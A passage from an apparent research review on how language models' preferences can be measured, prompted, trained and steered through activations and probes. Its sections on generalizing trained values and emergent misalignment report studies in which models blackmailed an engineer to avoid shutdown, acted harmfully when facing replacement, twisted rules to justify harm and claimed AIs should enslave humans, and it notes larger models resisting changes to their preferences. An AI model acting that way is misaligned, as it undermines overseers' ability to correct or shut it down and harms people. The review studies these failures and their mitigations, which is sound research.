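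$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-L(a')}}$$

where $L(a)$ is the action's expected loss. Actions with lower expected losses are more likely, but the model can still make occasional odd choices. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, so the results are in terms of $c_{FN}/c_{FP}$ and $c_D/c_{FP}$. The estimates don't depend on very precise probabilities. When the researchers added noise that changed the probabilities by about 10%, the median ratios from ordinary decisions changed by at most 2.5%.

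Next, they put a set of costs in the prompt and inferred the ratios again from the new decisions. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling a ratio and halving it count as equally large changes:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\log(\text{baseline}/\text{result})}{\log(\text{baseline}/\text{target})}$$

Suppose a model initially treats a missed illness as 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt specifies a ratio of 2. If the model's new decisions imply a ratio of 4, progress is log(8/4) / log(8/2), or 0.5. A new ratio of 2 would give a progress of 1, a ratio of 1 would overshoot at 1.5, and a ratio of 16 would give −0.5 because the model moved away from the target.

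Most ratios moved in the right direction, but many fell short or overshot, and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, defined as 80 to 120% of the way there. Its ratio moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1's ratio moved the wrong way most often. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short.

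Some of these misses may be trivial. If the baseline ratio is 2.2 and the target is 2, a result of 2.4 scores −0.91 on the progress measure, almost a complete reversal, although the ratio has hardly changed. The measure is most useful when the baseline is far from the target.

A model might also accept the stated costs but fail to work out which decision they imply. To follow them exactly, it has to estimate a probability, multiply it by two of the costs and compare the results with a third. GPT-5 did better with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning, which fits this explanation. The hospital would get the wrong decisions either way, but if the problem is arithmetic, giving the model a calculator could fix it.

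After steering, the models often seemed to act on a fairly consistent set of costs that differed from the one in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each prompt would have reduced losses if the model had fully adopted the stated costs, and this correlated at 0.56 with the actual reduction. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used costs inferred from the steered decisions, though some of that rise was inevitable because the inferred costs came from the same decisions they were used to predict.

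### Asking a model for its own weights

If models could report the costs behind their decisions, a user could ask for those costs to check whether an instruction had worked. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models can do this. For each model, they worked out the best decisions under two sets of costs, one that the model gave when asked and one inferred from its decisions. The table shows how often the model's ordinary decisions matched the best decisions under each set.

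| Model | Costs the model gave | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

There were three possible actions, so picking one at random would match a third of the time, and the costs that GPT-5 gave with minimal reasoning matched less often. Describing a specific patient before asking for the costs raised the match rate for Llama to 60.4%, close to the figure for inferred costs, but lowered it for DeepSeek R1 to 32.4%.

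The inferred costs have an advantage over the costs the models gave, because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. The advantage is probably small, since the researchers could adjust only three numbers. A more serious problem is that some models deferred almost every time, so costs that put deferral near zero will match almost all of their decisions. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes cases, the inferred costs matched 98.6% of decisions, and the costs the model gave matched 0.0%.

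Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what the relative costs "should be" in a clinical decision support system, but the comparison requires asking which costs the model was using. A doctor might sincerely say that missing a heart condition is twenty times as bad as a false alarm and still order tests as if it were five times as bad. The low matches show that a model's recommended costs are a poor guide to its decisions, but the model might still be able to describe the costs it uses if asked directly.

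### Answers that barely move

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, proposed a general measure of how far prompts can steer a model. They gave six small open models a principle to follow, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", then asked whether the model would say something like "I take a haphazard approach to tasks". Their index is roughly the change in the model's answers divided by the full distance between the two extremes. A model that goes from showing a trait 75% of the time to showing it 95% of the time scores 0.20. The score is negative if the answers move away from the target.

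With one principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B scored an average of 0.22 when steered towards a trait and 0.56 when steered away from it. Granite 7B, an IBM model, averaged 0.05 and 0.16. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models are hard to steer along some dimensions and easier to steer in one direction than the other.

The index may exaggerate this resistance, because it divides by the whole range rather than by the room a model has left to move. If Llama started at 75%, it could gain at most 0.25, so a score of 0.22 would be nearly complete success. Adding the scores for the two directions avoids this problem. Opposite principles moved Llama's answers about 78% of the way from one extreme to the other, but Granite's only 21%, so Llama was quite easy to steer and Granite was not. Both models are old, and the test was easy because the principles and the questions about a trait came from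 the same collection of statements.

Describing a person is a less direct way to steer a model than stating a principle. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) randomly generated 200 fictional people, specifying age, sex, country, religion, income, job and other traits. They told seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to answer two questionnaires about morals and values as each person. On average, about 60% of the answers to a question were the same option out of six.

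The personas changed answers about harm and fairness much less than answers about loyalty, authority and purity. Around 90% of answers about harm and fairness fell on two neighbouring options, compared with 62 to 68% for the other three subjects. The change in the distribution of answers, measured from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), was about 0.29 for harm and fairness and 0.43 to 0.48 for the other three. In the three models where the researchers examined individual attributes, a persona's religion had a large effect on its score for tradition, which averaged 2.48 out of 6 for personas with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christian personas.

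Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to strong built-in values, which they think training on harm and fairness reinforces. But they had no target answers, so they could measure how much the models' answers changed but not whether they were accurate. One question was whether hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do. A farmer in Brazil and a clerk in Poland might well both agree, and then a model would not be wrong to give the same answer for both. To tell whether the models' answers changed too little, we would need to know how much real people with these attributes differ.

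The 0.99 correlation between average answers across three separate sets of 200 people is also not evidence of inertia. Averages over large random samples from the same population should be similar even if every individual answer depends on the persona. The clustering of answers within a set is better evidence, though a description of someone's age and job has little bearing on how a model should answer a question about cruelty. When Rozen and colleagues told models what a person cared about, the answers changed in the expected directions.

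A model's preferences may also fail to shift because the user hasn't found the right words. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), people had five attempts to make a model rewrite a headline into a target version, without using words that appeared only in the target. They did poorly across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although any of the models could have printed the target if told to copy it. Someone who can state a preference directly has an easier task, but people often can't put exact numbers on what they want. Retraining a model or altering its internal activity is generally more effective than prompting, as Miehling and colleagues note, but many users have no access to either method.

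### Changes nobody asked for

Even when an instruction works, it may change more than it was meant to. In the clearest example, Yamin and colleagues tried to change models' beliefs without changing their preferences. They added the probability of illness to the prompt without mentioning how bad each outcome would be. The models became more decisive, as though deferring had become worse relative to a false alarm. This happened even when the added probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which should have added no information.

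The effect was large enough to make predictions inaccurate. If better probabilities had changed only the models' beliefs, the predicted improvement in their decisions should have matched the actual improvement, but the correlation between the two was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers allowed for the change in the inferred costs, though they had again inferred these costs from the decisions they were predicting.

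The wording of the question is a simpler explanation than a change of preferences. The prompt asked "Can you make a decision" about whether the patient was likely to have the condition, and "No" was scored as a deferral. That sounds like a question about whether there is enough information, so a model that has just read a probability can sensibly answer "Yes" without caring any less about mistakes.

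Telling the models how bad each mistake would be also changed the probabilities they gave for the same patients, although the harm of missing an illness has no bearing on whether the patient is ill. Llama's estimates typically shifted by 22 percentage points, compared with 10 when the researchers repeated the ordinary question. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 11 and 9, so there was little effect beyond the usual variation.

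Text with no apparent connection to values can have side effects too. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), ChatGPT gave a different level of importance to achievement after a conversation about the programming language C++ than after one about Python. Its answers about stimulation also differed depending on whether it was given a passage about gospel or jazz. In newer models, an instruction can also change preferences it doesn't mention. Ren and colleagues found that altering a simulated user's attitude to risk changed the model's choice of phone case.

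Unwanted changes are hard to detect in most steering experiments, because researchers usually measure only the preference they are trying to change. Mahajan and colleagues' attempt to make models follow their own value rankings is a partial exception, since it covered 16 values at once. It made many models less consistent. A better test would try to change one preference and measure a range of others before and after. It would also run the original prompt repeatedly to show how much those preferences vary without steering.

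It would also need to cover the role people will use the model in. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared models acting as advisers with the same models acting as agents that make decisions. The role changed their expressed values more than the language, the theme or the temperature did. The shift was 0.071 for DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.461 for GigaChat 2 Max. A hospital that has checked a model's priorities when it advises doctors would therefore need to check them again before letting it order tests on its own.

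## Can training or changes to a model's internals make its preferences steerable?

Khan and colleagues tested steerability only with prompts. A hospital that can't get the right weighting from an instruction might still get it by retraining the model, which changes its parameters permanently, or by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs.

### Training on a simulated assembly's votes

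Mazeika and colleagues proposed replacing a model's values with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people drawn by lot to represent the public. They simulated the assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play six Americans for each question, with age, job, income, state and other traits taken from US census data. Each of the six voted for one of two outcomes. If four voted for the first outcome, the training target was a 67% probability of choosing it.

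The researchers then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to match these percentages on 10,196 questions. To protect its other abilities, they also penalised changes in its internal activity on ordinary text. On 2,550 questions left out of training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

Training therefore moved forced choices close to a target chosen in advance, which prompts often fail to do. But this was an easy test of extrapolation, because the researchers held out questions rather than outcomes. There were only 373 outcomes, and each appeared in about 55 training questions on average.

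Mazeika and colleagues also asked the model open questions. It named the outcome with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. They take this to mean that the model still uses its utilities, but the rate could also have stayed similar because training didn't change the model's favourite answers to those questions. Questions where the assembly's favourite differed from the model's original one would help distinguish between these explanations.

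Half the assembly's members were Democrats and half were Republicans, with no independents. The prompt told Democrats to "not assume far left ideologies" and Republicans to "not assume moderate ideologies", which presumably pulled the votes to the right. The members also voted without the discussion that is much of the point of a real assembly. The trained model moved away from the cluster that most models form on a map of US political positions. The group describes this as reduced political bias, but the wording of the prompt may explain some of the movement. None of this affects whether the training works, since a developer could substitute a better target.

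Larger models in the same study were less willing to accept large changes to their future preferences. This doesn't necessarily mean they would be harder to retrain, because a developer can change a model's parameters even if the model states a dislike of being changed. The assembly experiment used only one small model, so it can't show whether larger models are harder to retrain.

### Adding a direction to a model's activity

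As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers without retraining. A researcher gives the model many pairs of texts that differ in one respect, for example a dilemma followed by a secular choice and the same dilemma followed by a traditional one. Subtracting the traditional activations from the secular ones, and averaging over all the pairs, gives a direction $v$. While the model answers a new question, the program replaces the activations $h$ at certain layers with

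$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 5) for secular endings and (1, 5) for traditional ones. The direction would be (1, 0), and a strength of 0.5 would turn activations of (3, 4) into (3.5, 4). A negative strength pushes the other way.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used this method on three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They worked with two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. They turned survey questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used half the dilemmas to find the directions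 and the other half to test them.

Steering the models along one dimension also moved them along the other, so a developer who made a model more secular would also change its attitude to self-expression. The unintended shift was 72% as large as the intended one for Llama, 77% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen. Adding a description of a country to the prompt lowered Llama's figure to 53%, but Gemma's and Qwen's stayed above 70%.

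Dang and colleagues point out that the two dimensions are also related among people, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries. If both dimensions are equally spread out, a country one unit higher on the first would on average be about 0.47 units higher on the second. The models' dimensions therefore seem more tightly linked than people's. But some of the link may come from the measurement, because the researchers calculate a model's position on each dimension from all ten survey topics. A change on the five topics for one dimension can therefore slightly alter the position on the other.

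Steering could still bring a model much closer to a target country. On the map formed by the two dimensions, Qwen started 3.59 units from India. A detailed prompt describing typical Indian survey answers reduced this distance to 2.40, and adding the steering direction reduced it to 0.63. The same two steps reduced Llama's distance only from 2.45 to 2.20 and then to 1.86. For Gemma and Denmark, adding the direction to the detailed prompt increased the distance from 1.19 to 1.63. Steering also had an advantage over the prompts, because the researchers had chosen the steering strength separately for each country to minimise this distance on other dilemmas.

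There was a cost in general ability. In the worst case, Gemma's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 60.8% to 53.0%.

All the test dilemmas were new, but they had the same two-option format as the dilemmas used to find the directions, and the same model wrote both sets. As a check on the dilemmas, 65 people in Vietnam answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. Their two sets of answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics. For trust, one of the six, the correlation was −0.30, so people who expressed more trust in the survey apparently tended to choose the less trusting option in the dilemmas. This makes it hard to say what a shift on the trust dilemmas means.

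### From currency trading to sharing money

A stronger test is to build a direction in one setting and use it in another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) did this with the dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. A model decides how much of a pot of money to offer another player, and it keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses. A purely selfish player would offer nothing. Most of the open models tested offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing.

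The researchers built their directions, which they call control vectors, from pairs of prompts for a disguised version of the game, in which a currency trader may offer a buyer a discount. One prompt in each pair described the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent". When they applied the vectors to models playing the ordinary dictator game, offers shifted considerably, towards zero when steered one way and towards half when steered the other. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when they steered it at extreme strengths.

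A large shift in offers doesn't require a large change in the underlying preference. Cook and colleagues model a player who dislikes keeping more than the other player gets:

$$\text{utility} = \text{own share} - \alpha \times (\text{own share} - \text{other's share})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on inequality, not the steering strength. Keeping one more dollar adds 1 to the player's own share and 2 to the gap between the players, so it is worth doing only if $\alpha$ is below ½. Apart from random variation, a player with a weight of 0.49 keeps everything and a player with a weight of 0.51 splits the pot equally. The unsteered models fit this pattern. Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little, had an estimated weight of about 0.17, and Phi 4, which usually offered close to half, had an estimated weight of 1.48. A vector that changed a model's weight only slightly could therefore change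 its offers a lot if the weight crossed ½.

Personas were much less effective. Describing a fictional person in the prompt explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any other model's. Putting the sentence about being fair or rational directly in the prompt would be a closer comparison, since the vector came from that sentence. If the sentence worked just as well, the vector's main advantage would be its adjustable strength.

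Vectors were less reliable in a job-search task. Each day, the model either accepted a job offer permanently or drew unemployment benefit and waited for another offer. The researchers inferred its patience from the lowest wage it would accept. New vectors for patience and risk tolerance shifted Phi 4's choices across a wide range, but had no effect on Gemma 3's at any strength. Gemma 3 had the most consistent wage threshold of all the models, so erratic choices don't explain the failure. Cook and colleagues suspect that the task is too complex, or that models represent some preferences too diffusely for a single vector to capture.

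### How far trained values spread

The hospital would want a trained value to hold in situations the training didn't cover. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether this happens comes from research on misconduct. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models acting as agents in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training models not to do this, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

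The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that encouraged the model to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%. The model had resisted temptation in both sets, so the larger reduction probably came from the reasons it gave.

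In a third dataset, which didn't use those scenarios, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to almost zero, about the same result as training on 85 million tokens of the best transcripts about temptation. The advice-trained model also did best overall on a separate automated audit. Training on cases like the test, by contrast, improved results on the test but didn't reduce misconduct on held-out audits.

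The quality of the advice mattered. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

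The trained values still depended partly on the name used. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was called something other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude ought to treat these as the same question, so the difference shows a lack of stability.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that background documents can determine how a model generalizes a preference. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed these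 preferences. The first copy came to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

This also matters for extrapolability, because a researcher who measured only the two models' cheese preferences would find no difference between them and could not predict how they differ on anything else.

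The same method reduced harmful actions in scenarios where a model learned that its company might replace it. The rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, although training used only short conversations. Li and colleagues also compared a plain set of rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions helped. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its rules to justify harm in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 2% with the explanations and 12% with the extra rules.

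Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) gives a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on ethical advice. Kutasov's group found methods whose effects spread further than those of the obvious method, but they tested a limited set of scenarios and warn that their methods may not work as well in more capable models.

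Good results on a chosen test are becoming easier to obtain, which makes it more important to keep separate tests that nobody trained against. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked autonomously on ten kinds of failure, such as violations of privacy, and found training methods that improved the target benchmarks for all ten without reducing the models' capabilities.

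### When narrow training spreads too far

Training can also change behavior it wasn't meant to affect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, and its answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the selected questions.

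The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples requested it for a computer security class. So the code's apparent purpose mattered, much as the explanation did in the cheese experiment. Plausibly, the model learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly write bad code, and applied it elsewhere.

A developer who trains a narrow preference into a model can't assume that it will stay narrow. In a milder example described earlier, training a model on right-leaning answers about economics also shifted its views on crime.

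### Training for consistency

Developers can also train for stability itself. Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They took a plain question and added text that shouldn't change the answer, such as a hint about what the user believes. They then trained the model either to give the same answer it had given to the plain question or to have the same internal activity as it had on that question. They wanted to reduce flattery and stop users from talking a model out of its safety rules.

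A developer could apply the same idea to preferences by training a model to give the same answer when the options swap places or the scale is reversed. This would reduce position bias, but someone would still have to decide which answer the model should consistently give. Training could make GPT-4o's ranking of countries or its "no preference" answers more consistent without showing that either was its real preference.

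The test would need to include format changes that the training didn't. A model trained on swapped options might have learned to handle only swapped options, as Sonnet 4 learned to resist the temptations it had practised on.

### Control and side effects

The methods differ in how precisely they act and in how far from the training format researchers tested them.

| Method | What changed | Side effects | Test in another format |
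|---|---|---|---|
| Training on assembly votes | Choices among 373 outcomes | Open answers matched utilities slightly less often | Open questions, inconclusive |
| Steering cultural values | Choices in dilemmas | Large shift on the other dimension, some loss of ability | None, only new dilemmas |
| Control vectors for fairness | Offers in the dictator game | Effects on other preferences unknown | Yes, from currency trading to the dictator game |
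| Training on ethical advice | Misconduct in fictional scenarios | Broad change intended | Yes, from conversations to agents' actions |
| Training on insecure code | Answers on many topics | Broad and unintended | Yes, from code to conversation |

Training on votes came closest to producing a specified set of preferences, and the effects of training on advice spread furthest in the intended direction. No experiment here trained a model to make an exact trade-off, such as four false alarms to one missed illness, and then found the same ratio in its decisions on a different kind of task. The hospital would need that result before it could rely on the model's weighting outside the cases it was trained on.

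## Why do models fail these assumptions?

Whether a developer can get that result depends partly on why models fail now. If a model changes its answer because it has no view on the matter, a better prompt won't uncover one. If it has a view but applies it carelessly, more time to reason might be enough. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations:

- The model can imitate many characters, and the prompt affects which one answers.
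- Training on human approval rewards answers that suit the person asking.
- The model has no preference on the matter, so position and surface features decide.
- People disagree in the training text, and the model reproduces their disagreement.
- The model has a preference but applies it unreliably, especially without time to reason.

### Choosing without a preference

A model with no preference between two options may still choose between them systematically. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two numbers, two first names or two fictional cities, where there is rarely a good reason to favour either. They used 200 pairs of each kind, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, and tested whether 29 features of the options predicted the choices.

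The models chose the larger number between 70 and 79% of the time, depending on the model. In 65 to 75% of cases, they chose the name that was more popular among babies born in 2020. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time.

The wording strengthened some of these tendencies and weakened others. Asking which name the model "would put first" understandably made it favour alphabetical order, but most of the other effects had no obvious explanation. For names, the best single ranking contradicted 10 to 28% of the choices under all but one of the wordings, but only 7% when each choice was decided by a majority across wordings. Combining the wordings therefore revealed a shared tendency, though the model may only be favouring recent names that start with a vowel.

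The preference for larger numbers may affect the results of the experiments on human lives. A model that only favours larger numbers would choose to save 60 people over 40, and so would appear to care about lives. Describing the outcomes as deaths would distinguish the two motives, because a model that cares about lives should then choose the smaller number.

The order of the options can also determine a model's choice when their content does not. When four models compared summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed 24 to 53% of their verdicts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found position bias concentrated in choices between options of similar utility, and a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports the same pattern for models that judge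 answers. This pattern is equally consistent with a model having no preference between the options or only a weak one.

### One ranking applied badly, or several rankings

If a model has a preference but applies it unreliably, its answers should vary around the same centre in every format, and reasoning should reduce the variation. Models do sometimes fail to use what they have worked out. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that the sum was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They attribute the error to a strong habit of answering "No" to simple questions like this. A similar habit could override a preference.

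Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made choices more coherent at every size of GPT-5.4. But reasoning may also change the preferences themselves. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that reasoning made models' value scores more predictable but also shifted them towards self-enhancement (values such as power) and conservation (values such as security). This shift is a little surprising if reasoning only helps a model apply preferences it already had. It isn't conclusive evidence that the preferences changed, because random errors pull choices towards an even split, so removing those errors can also move the average.

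In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain models' inconsistent choices. Seven open models compared 50 items in each of four categories: jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

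If a model has one ranking and the noise is equally large for every item, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter rule that the ladder test also relied on. For nearly every model and task, the violations were larger than these two conditions allow. They remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so wording and order can't fully explain them.

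As with the ladder test, though, choices based on a single ranking can break the stricter rule if some items are noisier than others. In Mazeika and colleagues' utility model, unequal noise still can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues propose that the model has several rankings, each consistent, and draws one of them for each choice. Suppose it has three, equally likely:

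- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The model will therefore choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although no single ranking contains a cycle. Voting theorists have long known that elections can produce cycles in the same way.

Mixtures of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings come from the incompatible values of the millions of people who wrote the training text and the people who later judged the model's answers.

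OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for city populations and 2.4 for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the dilemmas and about three for the jokes. If models needed extra rankings because they had copied disagreement about values, they should need them for moral questions and hardly at all for city populations. The extra rankings on factual questions look more like the result of competing shortcuts, such as judging a city's size by its fame or by its state, than of competing values.

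### The assistant as one character among many

Murray Shanahan and others argued in 2023 that a language model is best understood as playing roles. In Ajayi and colleagues' summary of this view, models are "superpositions of billions of possible characters, not one stable identity". Marks and colleagues develop the view into an account of training, in which a model first learns to simulate the many people and fictional characters in its training text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character.

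Several studies of models' internal activity support this. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and compared the average activity for each role. The roles differed most along a dimension with figures such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was near the consultants and reviewers. Gemma 2 27B had nearly the same dimensions before its assistant training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that the directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits form early in training and can still be used to steer the finished model. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants picked up traits from stories about human characters who resembled them, although the stories weren't about AI.

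Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant character. Coding and practical questions kept models in character, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature made them drift. Preference studies often include questions about shutdown or self-modification, so they may be testing models where that character is least stable. But the drift developed over the course of a conversation, and in most preference studies each question starts a new one.

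A model that always imitated the same steady character would give steady answers, so imitation alone does not predict unstable preferences. Casper infers a lack of stable preferences from models being "imitators deep down" (quoted in MIT News), but this also requires that small changes in the prompt change the character. That is plausible when the prompt assigns a role or a kind of writing, but much less so when options A and B swap places, since few characters prefer whatever comes first.

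The Assistant may also be less unified than a character in a novel. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the idea that later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so its values could be a mix of theirs. On that view, disagreement in the training text and the imitation of characters are parts of the same explanation.

### Copying what people chose

A model can also copy people's choices without adopting a character. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger amount, so this choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits.

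The models then chose between a guaranteed payment in one of the currencies and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the guaranteed payment more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. The effect was about as strong in another version, where people had accepted a smaller amount to get their favourite currency. The models copied people less often as copying became more expensive. In the version with a real favourite, the share of runs that followed it fell from 37.5% to 17.0% when doing so halved the expected payment.

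In another experiment, models copied the reported behaviour of 43 gamblers as readily as that of 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading a summary of research that reported strong loss aversion. After it read a summary of research that reported almost none, the figure was 1.04. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy because the papers described loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, which GPT-4o may reasonably have taken as a request to answer as the people in the research would.

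These experiments, which put the human choices in the prompt, show that models can pick up a preference from weak evidence about other people. This helps explain why incidental wording matters. The experiments do not show whether models absorb biases from their training text in the same way.

### Answers that suit the questioner

If training on approval causes the instability, answers should move towards whatever the person asking seems to want, and stay the same when only the order of the options changes. Some of the earlier results fit the first prediction. Models drifted towards a simulated user's outlook during conversations, and all 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Reasoning seems to reduce the instability somewhat. *Do LLMs Have Values?* measured how far social context shifted models' values overall, and the score fell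 from 1.58 to 1.39 when the models reasoned, although they became more sensitive to risk.

Later training can also produce preferences that appear when nobody is asking for the model's opinion. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than reply to, an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with other tasks, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before its assistant training was usually close to even.

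So the preference came from later training and reached beyond the Assistant's own replies. This doesn't show that approval caused the preference, because later training includes many other things. This finding also concerns tasks the model strongly likes or dislikes, where stability is least in doubt.

### Reading a preference from inside the model

If a model has no preference between two tasks, its internal activity should contain nothing that consistently ranks them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. The models repeatedly chose which of two tasks to do, from a pool of 6,000 that included real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task and then trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts the utility from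 the model's activations:

$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at the end of a prompt containing a single task, and $w$ gives each activation a weight. The model isn't choosing between tasks when the probe reads these activations.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. With a whole topic left out of the training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A similar formula based on another model's representation of the text predicted the utilities less well, so the probe probably captured more than the task's topic. The probe's output also changed with the model's preferences. After an instruction such as "You adore cheese", changes in the output correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices among tasks on the relevant topic.

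To test whether the signal affects choices, the researchers added the direction $w$ to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose the task with $w$ added between about 1% and about 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the intervention. A random direction had no effect. Gilg and colleagues picked the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that choice hardly matters for an effect this large. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points on close choices. Intervening at an earlier layer probably explains much of the increase, since the effect peaked at layer 23 and the first probe came from layer 31.

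The intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. A probe can therefore predict choices from a signal that researchers can't use to control them. Even in Gemma, the intervention might make a task more prominent rather than more attractive, and the researchers don't fully rule this out.

### The same signal under other personas

Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist, and tested the probe they had trained on the default Assistant. For every persona, the probe predicted choices better than the Assistant's own preferences did. The sadist's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15 and with the probe's predictions at 0.24. Adding and subtracting the probe's direction changed how often the six personas chose an option, from about 5% to about 95% on average.

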